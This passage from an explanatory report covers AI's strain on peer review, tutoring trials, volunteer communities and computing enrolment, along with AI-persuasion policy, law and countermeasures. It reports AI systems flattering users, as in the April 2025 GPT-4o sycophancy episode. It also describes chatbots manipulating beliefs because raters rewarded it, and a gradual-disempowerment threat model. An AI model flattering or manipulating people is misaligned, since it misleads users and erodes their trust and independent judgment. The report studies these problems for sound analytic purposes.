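Reviewing has not become easier at the same rate. If every paper needs three reviews, STOC's 99 committee members would each have to write or arrange about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers. The additional papers are not necessarily worse, and some may contain important results, but the committee has to read each one closely to find out.

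Submissions have risen, and AI is the most likely main cause, but no one has tested this directly. The best evidence linking AI to the number of papers comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They used software to detect signs of AI writing in the summaries of 2.1 million papers posted online between 2018 and mid-2024, then compared authors who began using AI with similar authors who had not. Output among those who began using AI rose by about 36% on a site for physics, mathematics and computing, 53% on one for biology, and 60% on one for social science.

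Kusumegi and colleagues state that they have not shown that AI use caused the increase they measured. For example, a researcher might start using AI because they have several finished projects to write up. The increase is also too small to explain the rise in submissions to STOC. If every author had started using AI and submitted 36% more papers, 800 submissions would have become about 1,090. But the data end before AI could do much of the mathematics, and a tool that helps prove theorems should add more papers than one that only helps describe them.

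The same study found that AI has made complex prose an unreliable sign of a careful paper. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to pass peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors who can no longer judge care from prose may rely more on an author's reputation, which would hurt the people who benefit most from AI writing help. Output rose most among researchers with Asian names, by as much as 89%, probably because many of them write in a second language.

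STOC's new rules are meant to make authors take more care. Each author may submit at most five papers, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work, and STOC's instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Reviewers don't have to watch the recordings, and 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would last almost 700 hours.

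One conference allows everyone, including reviewers, to use AI if they disclose it. Another, on fairness and accountability in computing, has replaced its ban on AI-generated text with a similar policy, according to *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026). In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) doubts that disclosure will help much in judging researchers. He expects people to word their disclosures carefully, or even misleadingly, once their careers depend on them.

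Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, also points out that the problem is older than AI. Universities were already counting papers, which gave young researchers a reason to publish many small results, and AI made that much easier.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 reached different conclusions about whether AI tutors help students learn.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
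|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | 18 middle schools offered Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor, which students seldom used | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| American university | Students of 30 instructors had access to a tutor built into their course | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

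*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), a study by Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes the AI tutor tested, reports that the tutor raised students' scores by more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

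The Tennessee result, from Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026), is weak evidence about whether the tutor works, because a tutor can't help or harm students who ignore it. It is better evidence about what happens when a school provides a tutor and lets students decide whether to use it.

The fall in grades at the university is the clearest unintended harm of the three. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026) compared separate classes of the same course, so differences in difficulty between courses can't explain the fall. A student in the middle of the class would have dropped to about the 36th percentile.

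An earlier experiment suggests that AI help with practice can lower students' later exam results. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that they took without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

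The likely reason is that the students with the ordinary chatbot got answers without doing the thinking that practice is meant to encourage. That could also explain the university result, and a teacher who directs the lesson may prevent the problem, as perhaps happened in Sierra Leone. But none of the three 2026 trials tested this explanation, and they differed in the students' ages, the subjects and the tutor. They show the effects of particular tutors, which is not enough to tell whether AI helps or harms learning in general.

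### Fewer students in computing

Undergraduate enrolment in computing at American colleges fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in computing fell by 18% and graduate enrolment by 27%. Most of the undergraduate decline came in the second year. Undergraduate enrolment across all subjects rose slightly, so a general decline in college attendance does not explain the fall.

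Enrolment figures don't show why students chose subjects other than computing, so they can't confirm the headline's explanation that AI is taking jobs. Students may have worried that AI would replace programmers, or they may have seen recent graduates struggling to find work. Computational Complexity's *Fall Jobs Post 2026* (2026) links the fall in enrolment to the weak job market for computing graduates. AI is one possible reason for that weakness. Another is that technology companies cut staff after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

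The steeper fall among graduate students suggests another cause. Many of them come from abroad, and American visa policy has become more restrictive. Some students may also have switched to the new AI degrees that universities are opening. If the official figures count any of these degrees under another heading, such as data science, they will overstate the fall in computing.

The observed fall coincides with the spread of AI, but that is weaker evidence than an association between AI use and students' choices would be. Researchers could learn more by comparing domestic with foreign students, or by asking applicants what they would have studied if they had expected more programming jobs.

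If fear of AI is part of the reason fewer students choose computing, the effect could last after the evidence behind that fear has changed. Students who avoided computing in 2026 would have graduated around 2030, and nobody knows how many programmers employers will want by then. Each student may be making a sensible choice on the available information, but if too many avoid computing, there could be a shortage of programmers.

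### Volunteers who were no longer needed

Decompiling a video game means working backwards from the finished program to readable source code. Hobbyists do this to learn how a game works, modify it or make it run on new machines. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years, and the website decomp.dev tracked their progress.

On 15 October 2026 the site's administrator, known as Encounter, announced that it was winding down because AI had broken the community side of decompilation. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that people were copying unfinished projects, completing them with AI and releasing the results without contributing to the originals. The site displayed each project's percentage of completion to motivate volunteers, but Encounter said this had become a "hollow numbers game" for people with AI subscriptions.

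decomp.dev closed only partially: it disabled its public index and stopped accepting new projects but continued to track existing ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*). Encounter objected to people who released barely working versions of games without understanding the code. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter did not consider AI itself the main problem and thought it could speed up the work considerably if used carefully.

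Encounter's statement is good evidence of why the site changed, because Encounter made the decision. It is weaker evidence about the whole community, which VGC describes as divided over AI. Players who wanted to run an old game on a new computer may well think they have benefited.

AI had become good enough to finish the volunteers' work at decomp.dev without them, but Jazzband, a group of volunteer programmers, closed because AI produced so much poor work that its members could no longer trust newcomers. Jazzband had let everyone who joined change its shared software. Its founder, Jannis Leidel, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that this was unsafe when only one in ten AI-generated contributions met projects' standards. He added that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws when fewer than 5% proved genuine.

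### Private gains and shared costs

In most of these cases, someone gains immediately while much of the cost falls on other people.

| Case | Immediate gain | Later cost | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots as companions | A user feels understood | The user, relatives and health services deal with any crisis | Clinical cases and lawsuits |
| Conference papers | An author completes more papers | Volunteers have more to review | Submissions doubled |
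| Tutoring | A student finishes an exercise | The student learns less, and later teachers have to fill the gaps | Exams and final grades |
| Decompilation | Someone releases a game quickly | A volunteer project loses contributors and a shared purpose | The administrator gave up |

The pattern fits the conference and the volunteer site best. When a student learns less or a user becomes dependent, much of the harm falls on that person and reaches shared institutions only later.

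The difficulty of the work used to protect some of these institutions, although nobody had planned it that way. Suppose a paper once took its author 200 hours to write and now takes 20, while three reviewers still spend ten hours each. The author used to spend far more time than the reviewers, so it made little sense to submit a careless paper. Now the reviewers together spend more time than the author. Similarly, decompiling a game was so hard that volunteers had to cooperate, and the cooperation was much of what they valued.

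People also tend to notice the harm late because the usual measures of success improve first. Users rate a flattering chatbot highly, authors publish more, students score better on practice problems, and a decompilation project gets closer to 100%. Warnings from research can also come late. Kusumegi and colleagues published their findings in December 2025 using data that ended in June 2024, and by then the models they had studied were well out of date.

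### Could these changes add up to a loss of human influence?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that many small, individually reasonable changes could leave people with little influence over society, even if no AI system tried to seize power. Their argument concerns structural risk and starts from why institutions serve people.

People get power partly from votes and laws, but Kulveit and his co-authors think they also get it from being needed. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to create things and pass them on. Because people can refuse to cooperate, they have some power even where they have few formal rights.

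As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less. Competition then makes it harder to keep people involved, since a company that insists on human staff may lose to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens. A government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy and educated. If most of its money came instead from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies.

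The paper argues that people's different kinds of influence could weaken together, making it harder to use one to protect another, such as by voting for a government that protects jobs. Companies that no longer depend on workers could spend more on lobbying, and AI-made media could change what voters ask for. By the time people wanted to reverse course, they might no longer be able to.

The decomp.dev case is a small example of how influence can depend on being needed. Volunteers had a say in how a game project was done as long as nobody could finish it without them. Once AI could finish it, others could ignore their wishes. But losing influence over a hobby is very different from losing it over a government, and none of the cases here measured a loss of political power.

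The argument also depends on AI becoming able to do nearly everything that institutions now need people for. Earlier machines replaced many workers, who found other work that machines could not do. People can also have influence without being useful, as pensioners do through their votes and savings. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property protect people only while institutions respect those rights, and that institutions may have less reason to do so when they no longer depend on the public. The central disagreement is whether rights could survive that change, which has no close historical precedent.

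In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended tasks, which would leave people with important work for longer. They call for institutional reform and for making society more resilient to AI's risks.

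STOC offers some support for this view. Its committee anticipated the problem and changed the rules before the deadline, without waiting for proof that AI was the cause. Submissions still exceeded its forecast, and nobody yet knows whether the committee can choose good papers from so many. STOC also controls who gets in, an advantage that many institutions lack. For example, the administrator of decomp.dev could not stop people from copying open code, and no committee decides how many students should study computing.

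Slow change would give institutions time to adapt, but it would not answer Kulveit's argument, which is more about where the changes lead than how fast they happen. A company that takes twenty years to replace its staff with AI still ends up without human employees. Kapoor and his co-authors therefore need both reforms that keep people's decisions meaningful and time to carry out those reforms. STOC's rules leave every decision to human reviewers but let them use AI to check papers that other people wrote with AI. If reviewers overrule their tools less often each year, the tools may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely, and the number of disagreements alone would not show which.

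## Which measures reduce these risks?

In experiments, a few changes to AI products have reduced harm, such as instructing a chatbot to use only accurate information. Labels tell people that AI made a message but don't reliably make it less persuasive, and general warnings can lower trust in true information as well as false. Most of the new laws are too recent to judge, and American courts have struck down some. Many measures depend on finding someone who means harm, so they do little about unintended harm.

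### Changing how the model behaves

The simplest safeguard is for a model to refuse a request. This works poorly for persuasion, because a student practising for a debate may ask for the same arguments for a candidate as a covert campaign would. In Chen and colleagues' tests of leading chatbots, only one conversation ended in a refusal. The Brennan Center found that refusals by image and video tools were sometimes easy to bypass.

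Restricting a chatbot to accurate claims seems more promising. In the experiments in which GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to raise belief in them. This makes sense if chatbots persuade people mainly by presenting facts, since few accurate facts support a false theory. The instruction would do less to prevent one-sided arguments for a political candidate, because there are usually plenty of true points in a candidate's favour. It also depends on the operator's cooperation, and someone running a downloadable model can leave it out.

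Some changes reduce unintended harm. Among the Turkish students who practised mathematics with AI, a version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented the fall in exam scores. In Röttger and colleagues' study of writing assistants, choosing the draft closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by more than half, though writers liked the result less.

### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

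AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion. Under this framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" for persuasion after safeguards. GPT-4o rated "medium", so this rule did not block its release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) removed persuasion from the categories it tracks. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of the problems it raises needed society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on its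 rules against political manipulation and campaigning, and on investigating misuse.

That definition of severity makes it almost certain that persuasion won't qualify, because a manipulated election could do great damage without causing deaths or financial losses that anyone could calculate. Still, the small effects found in ordinary use give OpenAI some reason to treat persuasion differently from biological weapons.

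Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI moved the problem to other policies, but these do not require a model to pass a test before release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objects that persuasion is no longer even a "research category". This omission matters even if persuasion is not yet dangerous enough to track, because OpenAI promises to develop better tests for abilities in the research categories.

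By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google does not quantify "substantially" and calls the threshold exploratory.

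If a model reaches the threshold, Google must develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release the model. Google can revise the safety case if monitoring after release finds problems.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests models for manipulation by measuring both efficacy, or how well a model changes people's minds and behaviour, and propensity, or how often it tries manipulative tactics. A model can score high on one and low on the other. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a manipulation assessment with independent testing. It also has sections on how well safeguards work against cyberattacks and weapons development, but none on safeguards against manipulation.

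OpenAI has since returned to the subject, at least in its written policy. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with a California law and a European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework lists harmful manipulation, including its use in influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks.

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
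| Before 2025 | Persuasion tracked from December 2023 | No threshold for manipulation |
| 2025 | Category removed in April | Threshold added in September |
| 2026 | Manipulation listed as a systemic risk in May, with no levels of severity defined | Threshold kept in April, still exploratory |
| Main safeguard | Monitoring after release | Testing before release, with monitoring afterwards |

OpenAI argues that monitoring is often a better safeguard against manipulation than testing a model before release. This is fairly convincing for influence operations. The Iranian operators behind the invented journalists needed only fluent English, which any good model can produce, so a test of persuasive ability would not have stopped them. But monitoring finds an operation only after it has started, and it can't cover copies of a model that run on someone else's computers.

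Google's approach has gaps too. Its threshold covers harm by people who misuse the model, so it is not designed for a chatbot that manipulates users because raters rewarded it for doing so. Google may also count a release as less risky if rivals offer a similar model with weaker safeguards. If every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for all, though the practice is reasonable for a single company. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes parts of the latest version but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgment.

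These policies are still changing. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers AI that uses subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, but only if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

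The word "effect" lets the Act cover unintended harm, because a regulator does not have to prove that a company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's introductory text also states that the company need not have intended the significant harm. But the word "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required, and lawyers can argue over whether it describes the company's aim or the way the technique works.

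The ban would be hard to enforce in a case like the hypothetical election chatbot, which argues for one candidate because raters liked its style. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique, that the technique impaired voters' judgment, that this changed some voters' choices, and that significant harm resulted or was likely. Six false claims out of thirty would help prove the first point but would not prove the others.

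The EU AI Act's labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Under a deal that the European Parliament and member states reached in May, companies had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it, though the rules are lighter for obvious satire and art.

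AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Newspapers therefore don't have to label every article that an AI tool helped to edit. The exception would probably also have covered the Iranian operation's columns if European newspapers had published them, since editors approved them. The operation misrepresented who had sent the articles, and an AI label would not have revealed the real sender.

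The most detailed European rules for leading models are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models.

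The Code requires makers of the most capable models to assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. Its definition of manipulation includes distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, particularly through long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect the influence. This definition fits what the survey experiments tested. Companies must also monitor models after release and report serious incidents. The Code is probably why OpenAI listed manipulation in one document a year after dropping persuasion from another. It has clearly changed companies' documents, but there is little evidence yet on whether chatbots behave differently as a result.

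European rules can have unintended consequences. A separate law on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, requires clear labels and limits the use of personal data to target voters. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply. This removed one route for manipulation but also made it harder for honest, little-known candidates to reach voters.

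### American deepfake laws and free speech

American states have mainly responded to election deepfakes by banning deceptive ones near an election or requiring a disclaimer. Both approaches can conflict with the First Amendment, which strongly protects political speech, including much false speech.

This problem arose almost immediately with California's laws. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. California then banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content and, in a separate law, required large platforms to block or label it. Kohls sued, and X and the satirical site the Babylon Bee later joined the legal challenge.

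In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both laws. The ban violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on its content, and the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with true speech. The law on platforms conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. A judge in Hawaii struck down a similar state law in early 2026, after another challenge by the Babylon Bee.

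These rulings leave room for some regulation of political deepfakes. A narrower California law, which was not part of Kohls's case, requires political committees to label AI-made advertisements. Older laws can also cover some conduct involving deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the fake Biden robocall $6 million for disguising the caller's number, an offence that does not depend on AI. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges over the same calls.

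Despite disclaimer laws, most of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan Media Project identified in the 2026 midterms had no disclaimer. Those advertisers did not necessarily break the law, because many state laws cover only deceptive depictions of real people or only the weeks before a vote.

### Finding coordinated accounts

Platforms can look for coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. Two users who each share ten links chosen at random from 1,000 would have 0.1 links in common on average (10 × 10 ÷ 1,000). If they instead share eight of the same links within minutes of each other, and 200 other accounts do the same, one operator may be running them all.

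People who care about the same cause also share the same links at the same time, so this method can mistake a real protest movement for a fake one. It can also miss AI accounts that vary their wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to train fake accounts to imitate the patterns of genuine movements. They therefore see detection as a way to slow manipulation and make it more expensive, not to prevent it.

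Proposed measures against swarms of AI agents include continuous monitoring with public audits, and testing detectors on simulated networks of these agents. Another proposal is optional "AI shields" that would let users label or hide posts that look coordinated. But swarm operators could abuse these tools by reporting real opponents as fake. None of these proposals has been tested on a real swarm.

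Platforms may also have little reason to look hard for fake accounts, because these accounts increase the activity figures that advertisers pay for. To change this, Schroeder and colleagues suggest publishing audited figures on bot traffic and refusing to pay for engagement from fake accounts. They warn that a government could misuse a badly designed law to punish platforms it dislikes.

Takedowns disrupt operations, but the operators can return, as those behind the Iranian operation that OpenAI banned in August 2024 did. The campaigns that had the widest reach in 2026 placed material in real news outlets, where a search for coordinated accounts would not have found it.

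Detection also helps only if warnings reach the people who need them. Just before the 2026 midterms, federal channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, according to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). Intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts, but cuts to federal programmes had made it harder to pass the information on. DiMolfetta's sources also described weaker cooperation between government and industry.

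### Proving where a file or an account comes from

A signed record attached to a file can prove its origin. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or an AI tool records how it made the file and adds a cryptographic signature. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the image or sound itself that special software can find.

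Signed records and watermarks are more useful for confirming a picture's origin than for detecting deception. A screenshot removes the signed record, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and a hostile operator can use a tool that adds neither. A picture without either one may therefore be real or fake. But a news photographer who can prove when and how she took a picture can rebut a politician who calls it fake, so signed records may do more against the liar's dividend than against deepfakes.

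The information can help users only if platforms show it to them. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it did so in a description that viewers had to open. From January 2027 a California law will require large platforms to show such records when they find them.

Requiring proof that each account belongs to a real person would make it more expensive to run large numbers of fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues think this is among the most promising measures, but they list serious drawbacks. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and dissidents may need anonymity to stay safe. Operators of fake accounts can also hijack verified ones. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically to catch hijacked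 accounts, and charging a small subscription fee. At a dollar a month, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $120,000 a year, which might deter a cheap contractor but not a government.

### Labels, warnings and lessons for users

Knowing that AI wrote an argument does not seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos, Chen Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI expert had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the label made no clear difference, although most people believed the label.

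Labels can affect judgments of accuracy. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested headlines on 4,976 people in Britain and the United States. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. The two results are compatible, because readers can weigh an argument for themselves but often have to take a headline on trust. A label shows how a message was made, which is a poor guide to whether it is right.

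Telling people that a chatbot is biased against them weakens its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison asked 2,144 Americans to talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to correct. Some first read a short message that the chatbot was biased against their party. The message reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and those who read it argued back more.

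Almost three-quarters of the effect remained despite the warning. A bigger problem is that the chatbot in this experiment was correcting mistakes, so the warning helped people keep a false belief. A politician can likewise call every chatbot biased to get supporters to ignore accurate answers.

Teaching people to spot false news involves a similar trade-off. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips that Facebook had shown its users, in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*. The tips lowered belief in false headlines and, to a lesser extent, in mainstream ones. Americans became 26.5% better at telling the two apart, and highly educated Indians became 17.5% better. The tips had no clear effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

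Emma Hoes and colleagues tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong (*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, 2024). All three reduced belief in false claims but also made people more doubtful of true ones.

Warnings often lower trust in true information, which is a serious drawback for people who mostly see accurate stories. A specific correction, such as telling voters that the man in a video is not the person he claims to be, should reduce that trust less than a general warning that anything could be fake.

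### Measures that need a culprit

Many of these measures work by finding or deterring people who intend harm, so they are much less useful against a chatbot that flatters its users or a feed that favours one side.

| Measure | Deliberate misuse | Unintended harm |
|---|---|---|
| Banning accounts and coordinated networks | Disrupts it, though operators return | Does not apply, because nobody is breaking a rule |
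| Google's manipulation threshold | Covers it | Helps only indirectly, through tests of the model's habits |
| EU ban on manipulative techniques | Covers it if significant harm is likely | May cover it, because the ban includes effects |
| Labels and proof of origin | Help honest people more than they stop dishonest ones | Do little, since users already know they are talking to AI |
| Changing a product that does harm | Does little, because operators can choose another model | Acts on the cause |

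The last measure requires a company to know that its product does harm. Testing before release can find some problems, but dependence or a slow change in opinion may appear only after months of use by many people.

### Measuring effects after release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It explained that the new version had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The company also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the restraints on flattery.

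The public noticed because the flattery was absurd. A chatbot that was slightly too agreeable, or slightly favoured one party, would attract few complaints. A company would need a randomised comparison that measures harm as well as popularity to detect either problem.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shows that such measurement is possible. With 2,566 people in its final survey, the study estimated the shift in attitudes to within about 0.035 standard deviations. The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people, so a company that surveyed a hundred times as many could narrow it to about 0.0035. Large AI companies have enough users to do this, but they would need people's consent and someone independent to check the results.

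Measuring a chatbot's replies is easier than measuring harm to its users, but less informative. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a new model gave unsatisfactory answers 65% to 80% less often in conversations about subjects such as psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. The change is probably an improvement, but these figures don't show how many fewer people came to harm.

### Access for researchers and duties to respond

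Companies have mixed motives for studying their own products, because a finding of harm can lead to lawsuits or expensive changes. Independent researchers therefore need access to these products too. Researchers studying X's feed had to recruit and pay users because the company did not take part.

European law goes furthest here. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess their effects on elections and public debate. Since October 2025, the act has also let approved researchers request internal data from these platforms to study such risks. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The AI Code of Practice asks companies to give some independent evaluators access to their models after release. Researchers with access to a model can test its answers, but they would need usage data to learn how many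 people received them.

Uuk and colleagues argue that AI companies should be responsible for harm to society, beyond identifying narrow risks. Existing duties to respond to incidents suit sudden events better than slow ones. OpenAI, for example, has a plan for detecting a safety incident, finding its cause, fixing it and reporting it to the authorities if the law requires. A gradual loss of trust or growing dependence may never produce an incident to report.

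Some newer rules deal directly with harm to ordinary users. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year on how often they refer users to crisis services. Those reports will count referrals, so the state would still have to compare users' outcomes to learn whether the rules help.

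A broader duty could set out in advance when a company must act. For example, a regulator might require a company to change or withdraw a feature if a randomised comparison finds that it makes more than one extra user in 1,000 dependent. Choosing that threshold would be a political decision, because a feature that harms one person in 1,000 may help many others. But fixing it beforehand would prevent a company from deciding, after seeing the results, that the harm was too small to matter, and would hold its competitors to the same standard.
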